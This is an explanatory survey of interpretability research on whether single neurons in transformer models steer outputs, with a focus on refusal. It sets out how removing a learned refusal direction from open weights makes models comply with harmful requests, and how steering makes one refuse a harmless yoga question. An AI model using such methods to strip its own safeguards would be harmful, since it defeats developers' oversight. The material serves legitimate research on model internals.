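# Whether Single Neurons Can Steer What a Language Model Says, Including Its Refusals

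## What a neuron is, and what it would mean for one to control an answer

A large language model, the kind of neural network that chatbots run on, uses the words so far to compute which word is likely to come next. It contains hundreds of thousands to millions of small units called neurons. A researcher with a copy of the model can change one neuron's output while the model runs and see what happens to the answer. Several 2026 studies report that changing certain single neurons changes the answer a great deal. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) describes one neuron that switches a Qwen model's output from English to Chinese, and another that makes a Llama model treat addition as multiplication.

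The stakes are higher for refusal. Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. If one neuron could turn that behaviour off, anyone holding the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) could remove a safeguard with a very small change. Liu calls such a neuron a jailbreak vulnerability, and counts a neuron's inability to do this as a form of robustness. Which group a neuron belongs in depends on what a neuron does inside the model and on what "control" means.

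### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

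That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then runs through a stack of layers, each with two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Each block computes an output vector and adds it to the stream. With xᵢ for the stream at position i, one layer does this:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

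xᵢ′ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. This matters for single neurons because whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted average of vectors computed at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. A neuron's output at one token can therefore affect later tokens only if later attention blocks carry it forward or if it changes the text the model produces.

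Before each block, the model normalizes a copy of the stream. Meta's first Llama models, described in *LLaMA* (2023), use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The block's input therefore depends on the stream's direction but not its length. The stream itself keeps its length, so adding a vector of a given size changes the direction of a short stream more than that of a long one.

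After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector. It converts the scores to probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs, and the opening words ("I cannot", or "Sure, here is") are part of the input to every later run.

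### One neuron

The neurons are in the MLP block. In the original transformer, this block consisted of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried versions with a third matrix that acts as a gate. These predicted missing text somewhat better than the two-matrix version, but Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. One of the variants, SwiGLU, is now standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

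A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a gate vector g, an up vector u and a write vector v. If x̂ is the normalized stream, the neuron's activation is the single number

a = SiLU(g · x̂) × (u · x̂), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the neuron adds a × v to the stream. The word "neuron" here means the unit whose value is a, taken after the multiplication by the gate and before the down-projection, the matrix whose columns are the write vectors.

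SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so a strongly negative gate shuts the neuron off regardless of what the up vector contributes. The up vector's factor can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The prompt determines the size and sign of the write, but training has already fixed the line along which the neuron writes.

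For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and x = (7, −5, 1). The mean of the squares is (49 + 25 + 1) / 3 = 25, so RMSNorm divides x by the square root, 5. With the learned constants set to 1, this gives x̂ = (1.4, −1, 0.2). Let the gate vector be (1, 0, 3), the up vector (0, −1, 2.5) and the write vector (0, 0.6, −0.8).

- Gate: 1.4 + 0.6 = 2, and SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76.
- Up: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
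- Activation: 1.76 × 1.5 ≈ 2.64.
- Write: 2.64 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) ≈ (0, 1.59, −2.11).
- New stream: (7, −3.41, −1.11).

If the input is (7, 5, 1) instead, the gate value is still 2, but the up value is −0.5. The activation is then −0.88, and the neuron writes (0, −0.53, 0.70), which points in the opposite direction from before.

The output of an MLP block is the sum of such writes, one per neuron. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum to work out how one write in an older, ungated model affects the next token if nothing else intervenes. Adding a × v changes the score of each token w by a × (e · v), where e is the output vector of w. This multiplies the token's probability by exp(a × (e · v)), before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The paper also tests whether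 changing the writes can control what a model generates. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, turning up ten chosen write vectors cut the toxicity of the generated text by almost half. However, the formula covers only a write's direct effect on the output. A write in an early layer also changes the input of every later block, and the formula leaves out how those blocks respond.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 2.3 million, and the 405-billion-parameter version has about 6.7 million. Qwen3-8B has 442,368, based on the dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Qwen3-30B-A3B splits each MLP into 128 "experts" and runs eight of them per token, so only about 295,000 of its roughly 4.7 million neurons help process any one token.

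One neuron of Llama-3.1-8B has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, about 1.5 millionths of the model. The model has 458,752 neurons, each with a write vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so the write vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, and many neurons can push the stream partly in the same direction. From these numbers alone, one would not expect a single neuron to have much effect on an answer, so reports that some do are surprising.

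### Refusal, and the direction behind it

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only predicts the next token and may well continue a question with another question. Further training on conversations turns it into an instruct model (or chat model), which answers questions. Meta released Llama 4 in both forms (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). The two forms have the same architecture, so each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, but their weights differ.

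Refusal comes mostly from the later stage, in which developers usually train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, even when a user asks for something harmful. They can also leave out the harmlessness training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* is about models trained to comply with every request. Researchers need such models to measure dangerous capabilities that an ordinary instruct model would refuse to show.

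But models already refuse some requests before the later stage. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat versions 90%. Recent "base" models probably learned some of this from chatbot transcripts, or text that other models wrote, in their training data. That does not easily explain LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half the requests, although often by claiming not to understand them. Another older model, Pythia 12B, refused 13%.

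The standard account of how refusal works inside a model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. They tested the resulting candidate vectors on separate validation prompts and took the one that worked best as the model's refusal direction.

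When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the network, the models mostly stopped refusing. On 100 harmful instructions, the share of Llama-3 8B's replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

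The side effects were small. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points. Some smaller models did worse (Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics), and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13 models. The direction also seems to have been there before chat training. In the four pairs of models that Arditi and colleagues compared, the base model's stream lined up with it on harmful prompts much as the chat model's did. They call their work an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

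Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from one for refusing it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks the model cannot perform. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where identical directions would have a similarity of 1. Removing the direction for safety refusals still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50%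 on requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities.

Even so, the refusal direction is the benchmark for any claim about a single neuron. A neuron is at a disadvantage because researchers can fit a direction to data, choosing any line in a space of thousands of dimensions, whereas a neuron writes only along the line that training gave it, and only at one layer. Every neuron whose write vector v is not at right angles to the refusal direction r contributes a × (v · r) along r, and attention heads contribute too. Removing the direction eliminates all these contributions at once, while switching off a neuron eliminates only its own.

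### Four things that "control" can mean

"This neuron controls refusal" can mean at least four different claims. One can be true of a neuron while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of experiment to test it.

Saying that a neuron controls an answer can mean that the model needs the neuron's normal activation to produce it. Researchers test this by ablation. They replace the neuron's activation with zero or an average value on prompts that the model refuses, then check whether the refusals stop. If they stop, the model's ordinary computation depended on that neuron. If they continue, the result is less conclusive, because other components may supply the same signal or compensate for its loss. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed.

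Control can also mean that the neuron is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, at a value within its normal range. To test this, a researcher runs the model on a harmless prompt and sets the neuron to an activation it has on refused prompts, changing nothing else (one form of activation patching). If the model now refuses, that activation is enough to produce a refusal. The reverse test sets the neuron to its value from a harmless prompt while the model runs on a harmful one.

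A neuron's normal range of activation has to be measured, and the average is a poor guide to it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass through a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The normal range includes these rare, strong activations, and they may be the ones that matter.

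A weaker claim is that the neuron suffices when someone forces its activation far beyond any value it reaches on its own. Steering experiments test this by adding larger and larger multiples of the write vector to the stream. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the neuron's activations were 2.64 and −0.88. Forcing the activation to 100 changes the stream (7, −5, 1) to (7, 55, −79), which the next block receives as (0.13, 0.99, −1.42). The other stream, (7, 5, 1), arrives as (0.12, 1.10, −1.33). The two inputs differed plainly in their second entry before the push, but now they are nearly the same vector. The next block receives mostly the write vector and little of the prompt.

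Liu found that in a real model this operation flips a behaviour with some neurons and wrecks the text with others. A clean flip shows that the later layers respond to this write vector in a particular way, but not that the model uses the neuron for refusal without intervention. Arditi and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because the vector they added to induce refusal was as long as the actual gap between the average harmful and the average harmless stream.

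Steering also makes replies harder to score. A reply without "I'm sorry" might be an answer, a fluent evasion or gibberish, and counting refusal phrases does not distinguish among them. Arditi and colleagues added the safety classifier for this reason. Liu goes further and separates fluent replies that only fail to refuse from replies with specific, usable content.

The remaining claim is that the neuron is specific, meaning that it affects refusal and little else. Neither ablation nor steering shows this unless the researcher also measures other things under the same intervention, such as general ability, fluency and unrelated behaviours. Repeating the intervention on randomly chosen neurons also helps, because it shows how much damage any change of that size would do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) includes both checks.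 It examines how often models say in their output that they may be undergoing a test. Replacing the activations of 5,000 selected neurons with averages brought the rate of such remarks close to zero for every model and benchmark, while doing the same to 5,000 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The study scored refusal separately, on three benchmarks.

Specificity has degrees, and steering along a refusal direction is not specific to harmful requests. When Joad and colleagues steered three models toward refusal along each of their 11 directions, the models refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, in most cases above 90% of both. The steering acts on refusing in general, and a neuron could have the same fault yet pass every test that uses only harmful prompts.

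## Switching neurons off, pinning them and patching them

Nearly every experiment on a single neuron amounts to replacing its activation a with some other number a′ while the model runs. If v is the neuron's write vector, the residual stream at that token then changes by

(a′ − a) × v

The prompt, the weights, the earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer stay the same. Later layers recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream, and the researcher compares the result with an ordinary run. The methods differ in how they choose a′, the neuron's replacement activation, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

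Two made-up neurons show how. On four prompts, a steady neuron has activations of 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6, while a selective neuron has 0, 0, 0 and 10. Both average 2.5. Suppose each unit of activation in either neuron adds 0.4 to the answer margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. On the fourth prompt, the methods have these effects:

| Intervention | Steady neuron | Change in margin | Selective neuron | Change in margin |
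|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 2.6 → 0 | −1.04 | 10 → 0 | −4.0 |
| Set to the average | 2.6 → 2.5 | −0.04 | 10 → 2.5 | −3.0 |
| Copy from the first prompt | 2.6 → 2.4 | −0.08 | 10 → 0 | −4.0 |
| Double | 2.6 → 5.2 | +1.04 | 10 → 20 | +4.0 |
| Pin at 10 | 2.6 → 10 | +2.96 | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Add 10 write vectors | 2.6 → 12.6 | +4.0 | 10 → 20 | +4.0 |

In a real model the margin does not change in exact proportion to the activation, but zeroing the steady neuron still looks damaging, while replacing its activation with the average has almost no effect.

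### Zero, the average and other constants

Zero ablation removes everything the neuron writes, so it tests whether the output depends on the neuron writing anything at all. The output does depend on the steady neuron, but that neuron works like a constant term. It writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, so it gives later layers almost no information about which prompt they are processing. Its activation is also never zero without ablation, so part of the damage may come from giving later layers an input unlike any they had in training.

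Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation and so tests whether the model's output depends on how the neuron varies between prompts.

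Mean ablation's weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference set. If a neuron fires on every harmful request and the reference set contains only harmful requests, the average preserves the signal the researcher meant to remove. The average can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 2.5 for the selective neuron. On the first prompt, where that neuron is normally silent, mean ablation switches it on and raises the margin by 1.0.

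How closely zero and mean ablation agree depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon it tested. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where average activations often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

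Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information about the prompt, or it can "spoof" later layers by inserting false information. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better. Even if the values are drawn at random, the expected damage is an average over constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage zeroing does beyond that of the best constant must therefore come from spoofing.

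The experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as using its average. Most of the damage from zero ablation there came from zero being a bad replacement value. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the percentages may not hold for neurons.

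### Activations from another prompt

Resampling gives the neuron the activation it has on another prompt, usually a random one. This uses only values the neuron really takes, and it tests whether the neuron's value on this particular prompt matters. But the result depends on which prompt is chosen, and individually normal values can form an abnormal combination. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) replaced the activations of increasingly large random shares of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. Random resampling did by far the most damage, while replacing activations with their average or with zero did much less.

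Activation patching uses a source prompt that the researcher has chosen. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but give one component its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run.

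If copying a component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that can produce the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the component's original value. Patching changes a neuron only as much as its activation differs between the two prompts, so a neuron with a steady activation would show almost no effect.

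But a patch from the Colosseum prompt adds evidence for Rome as well as removing evidence for Paris, so it has a larger effect than removal alone. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in Qwen2.5-32B. For each of several language tasks, the researchers took the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most and intervened on them while the model did other language tasks. Accuracy fell by 19.6 points when they patched in values from a minimally different prompt with a different right answer (for example, "the keys" instead of "the key"), by 8.5 when they used zeros and by 6.2 when they used averages. They expected patching to have the largest effect because the swapped values push the model toward the wrong answer. They had also picked the neurons by estimating the effect of such a swap, which favours neurons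 whose values differ between the paired prompts. Picking them by the effect of zeroing would favour neurons whose values stay steady across prompts.

Patching results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the original prompt. Instead of swapping in a similar phrase, researchers often add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching MLP blocks. With swapped phrases, the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out. In GPT-2 small, the two methods picked out different attention heads for the Mary and John task. Noise seems to put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. With noise, heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

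The choice of measure also affects which heads patching finds. Some heads work against the right answer, so patching one of them should make that answer less likely. But after a phrase swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, which left little room for it to fall, and a test based on probability missed one of the two known heads of this kind. The difference between the two names' scores can keep falling, and measuring it revealed both heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping phrases and measuring score differences. They also found that patching several adjacent layers together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, so the effect of a group does not always reveal the effects of its members.

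### Scaling, pinning and adding

Scaling multiplies the activation by a constant, so an activation of zero stays zero and a negative one stays negative. It tests whether strengthening or weakening what the neuron already does on a prompt would change the answer. A neuron with zero activation on the test prompts will therefore seem irrelevant at every scaling factor.

Pinning holds a neuron at one value on every prompt, and often at every token. Zeroing a neuron and setting it to its average are both forms of pinning. Pinning tests whether a value is enough to produce a behaviour, whatever the prompt. But if a neuron that normally fires on one word is pinned to a nonzero value at every token, it becomes active at every position. The size of the change also varies between prompts, because it depends on the neuron's original value. In the table, pinning at 10 moves the steady neuron by 7.4 and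 does not move the selective neuron.

Adding a neuron's write vector v shifts the stream by the same amount on every prompt, whatever the neuron's activation. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection of Qwen3-8B's replies under single-neuron pushes, computes h + c × v, where h is the stream after the neuron's layer and c is set to give the added vector a chosen length relative to the stream's typical length. This tests how later layers respond to v, but not when the neuron fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and adding the vector directly removes the gating. Because c depends on the length of v, a neuron whose ordinary writes are tiny gets as long a push as one whose writes are large.

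### A group of neurons that looked important

The most thorough test of what such experiments prove began with a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can already understand most neurons in modern models. In the demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the answer became "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

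Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts Goodfire's experiment on 18 neurons as a real causal experiment with a suitable control, but asks how much of the group was necessary and whether other neurons could have had the same effect. Goodfire's write-up leaves out how the size of the group was chosen and what replaced the neurons' activations. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, rather than Goodfire's 18. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough that he could measure them all. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

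In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, six by measuring the effect of zeroing them and six by estimating that effect from gradients. Zeroing all 12 cut the answer margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged.

The group passed further checks that usually count as good evidence. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. Across the subsets, effects on rephrased questions correlated with effects on the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%.

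Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin moved by at most 1%, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. Using their average over other questions had no effect either. The reason is the same as in the made-up example. The neurons' median activation was 2.53 in absolute value, but on a given question they typically differed from their own average by only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changes its activation about twenty times as much as substituting its average.

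The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. The model depends on the group of 12 neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the group distinguishes one capital from another. The dependence is also moderate, since zeroing any subset of the 12 removed less than half the margin and never came close to changing an answer.

### From Scar to Simba

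Study 2 used questions whose wrong answers carry specific content. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step chains, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba (the "bridge") and then from Simba to Scar. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B got nearly all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. The experiment used chains that a model could answer with a reasonable margin.

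For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flips" when the model scores the bridge above the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Replies that began with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
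| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the answer, across chains | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Smallest subset for the Lion King chain | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Typical loss of margin on the neurons' own chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Typical loss of margin on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

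A loss above 100% means the answer has flipped. In 8 of the 28 flipped chains, changing a single neuron's activation was enough to flip the answer. The neuron was given an activation it has on a related question, so it wasn't pushed far outside its range. The models are small, though, and some of the answers were easy to overturn.

Confidence seems to explain part of the redundancy. A small margin is easy to overturn, so many small sets of neurons can do it. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more. The four chains that the full group failed to flip all had margins of at least 4.6. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data and calls the result exploratory. He also identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin, without checking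 the text the model would generate.

The groups in Study 2 were much more specific than those in Study 1. They worked almost as well on rephrasings of their own chain as on the original wording, but did little on other chains. On the rephrasings, the effects of subsets had correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 with their effects on the original. Patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it pushed toward Simba as well as away from Scar.

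Even so, some of the effect was plain disruption. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with values from the combined question of an unrelated chain, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. He does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge. All the results about small and alternative subsets are also relative to 12 preselected neurons. The selection method favours neurons that matter individually, so it could have missed neurons that work only in combination.

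In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar subset test on six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer. After "an", these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. The researchers measured effects with KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move from those of an ordinary run (0 means no change). Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons mostly gave values close to 0.

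In the reverse test, they kept the six neurons, plus four others that rank among the most influential on a wide range of prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was only 0.053.

With those other neurons already off, they then removed members of the six on 100 prompts. Removing any one left the average divergence almost unchanged, at 0.06 or 0.07. Yet keeping only the strongest neuron lowered it from 4.56 to 0.68. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who zeroed only that neuron would have concluded that it did nothing. In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

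Fact recall also seems to be spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### The controls a claim needs

Experiments on selected neurons need a comparison with the same number of random neurons from the same layers. In the study of grammatical agreement, setting the selected units to an average cut performance by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units cut it by 5.82%. Random neurons can be too weak a comparison, since most are nearly inactive on any given prompt and zeroing them changes little. Neurons as active as the selected ones make a stricter comparison, and Yavuz included some in Study 1. For his random control, he drew one set of neurons per question; several draws would show how much the result varies by chance.

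Study 1 passed the random-neuron test but failed the second control, in which the replacement values came from other questions. That control works only if the source prompts have the same form as the original but differ in the content being tested. For refusal, this means using harmless requests with similar wording. If the values came from other harmful requests, a neuron that detected harm would have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping the values would have almost no effect. The neuron would then look like one of the steady neurons in Study 1.

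Researchers also need to test neurons on prompts they did not use to choose them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set, so a neuron chosen on one prompt may be irrelevant to the next prompt of the same kind. But on 200 new examples per task, zeroing the recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size, by about half of the original accuracy. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

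Finally, researchers have to check what else the intervention breaks. Li and Subramani found that zeroing a task's own neurons cut its accuracy by 29.4 points more than zeroing other tasks' neurons with one attribution method, and by 26.8 points more with another. When they chose whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, the differences were only 0.7 and 5.4 points, because different tasks shared most of the same blocks. Han and colleagues found a similar separation in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Patching neurons chosen for one language task cut accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks, but by less than half a point on tasks outside language.

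The other tasks Li and Subramani used were arithmetic, logic, multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with a name, none of which requires a long reply. A model could stay accurate on all of them and still lose the ability to write a coherent paragraph, so a claim about refusal also needs a check of the model's full replies to ordinary requests.

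## How candidate neurons are found, and why gradients can miss them

Most of the experiments described so far began with neurons that someone had already picked. Finding them by trial and error takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run again for each neuron. Zeroing every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B in turn on 100 prompts takes about 46 million runs, and this shows only how the next token changes. Steering every neuron at ten strengths and generating 100 tokens each time would take 46 billion runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues noted in *AtP* (2024) that the computation grows in proportion to the number of components. Liu used trial and error to look for a neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a format for structured data, but found none among the 1,200 neurons searched, about a quarter of one percent of the model's neurons.

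Researchers usually compute a score that takes little compute for every neuron, then intervene only on the neurons that score highest. The choice of score matters because they don't test the low-scoring neurons.

### Scores from activations and gradients

The simplest score compares a neuron's average activation a on two sets of prompts, P and Q, such as harmful and harmless requests:

D = | mean of a over P − mean of a over Q |

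Computing D takes only ordinary runs of the model. But D doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the output, so a neuron that responds to harmful requests gets a high score whether or not it affects refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) accounts for this effect by multiplying the activation difference by d · v, where v is the neuron's write vector and d is the average output vector of one group of tokens (such as common English words) minus that of another (such as common Chinese characters). This is the direct effect that Geva and colleagues worked out, extended to two groups of tokens. If v is at right angles to d, the product is zero however much the activation changes.

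The other scores use gradients. Let M be a number computed from the model's output, such as the answer margin. The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the same calculation that drives training, gives this rate for every neuron at once. Gradient times activation is

G = a(x) × ∂M/∂a

where a(x) is the activation on prompt x. It estimates how far M would fall if a researcher zeroed the neuron. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching in the neuron's activation from a contrasting prompt x′:

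A = (a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂M/∂a

This needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Both formulas take the gradient at the neuron's ordinary activation and assume the gradient stays the same as the activation changes to its new value.

Integrated gradients drops that assumption by averaging the gradient along the way:

I = (a(x′) − a(x)) × ∫₀¹ g(s) ds

Here g(s) is the gradient when the activation is a fraction s of the way from a(x) to a(x′). If only this neuron's activation changes, I is exactly the effect of patching it. But computing I separately for each neuron would take more computation than patching it, so practical versions change many neurons together, using about ten backward passes, and the result is approximate.

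RelP keeps the form of attribution patching but changes the gradient:

R = (a(x′) − a(x)) × ρ

The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes M backward through the network and divides it at each step among the inputs, so that the total stays the same. In a Llama-style model, ρ is the gradient after four simplifications:

- The root mean square in RMSNorm counts as a constant.
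- The factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in SiLU counts as a constant.
- Attention weights count as constants.
- Where the gate and up values multiply, each gets half its usual gradient.

The last rule prevents double counting. For the product 2 × 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the product. Halving each gives 3 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 6.

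These simplifications can make the estimates much more accurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 sentences like the Mary and John example. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. These scores were for whole MLP outputs, not for individual neurons.

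The ranking of neurons can depend heavily on the score. In a made-up example, M rises by 0.5 for each unit of neuron A's activation and by 0.4 for each unit of neuron B's. Neuron C adds 0.2 × (a − 1)² to M, where a is its activation, so its effect is flat around a = 1 and steeper further away.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on x | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation on x′ | 6.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
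| Gradient at x | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Activation difference | 0.2 | 2.0 | **5.0** |
| Gradient times activation | **3.0** | 0.4 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.1 | 0.8 | **5.5** |
| True effect of patching | 0.1 | 0.8 | **5.0** |

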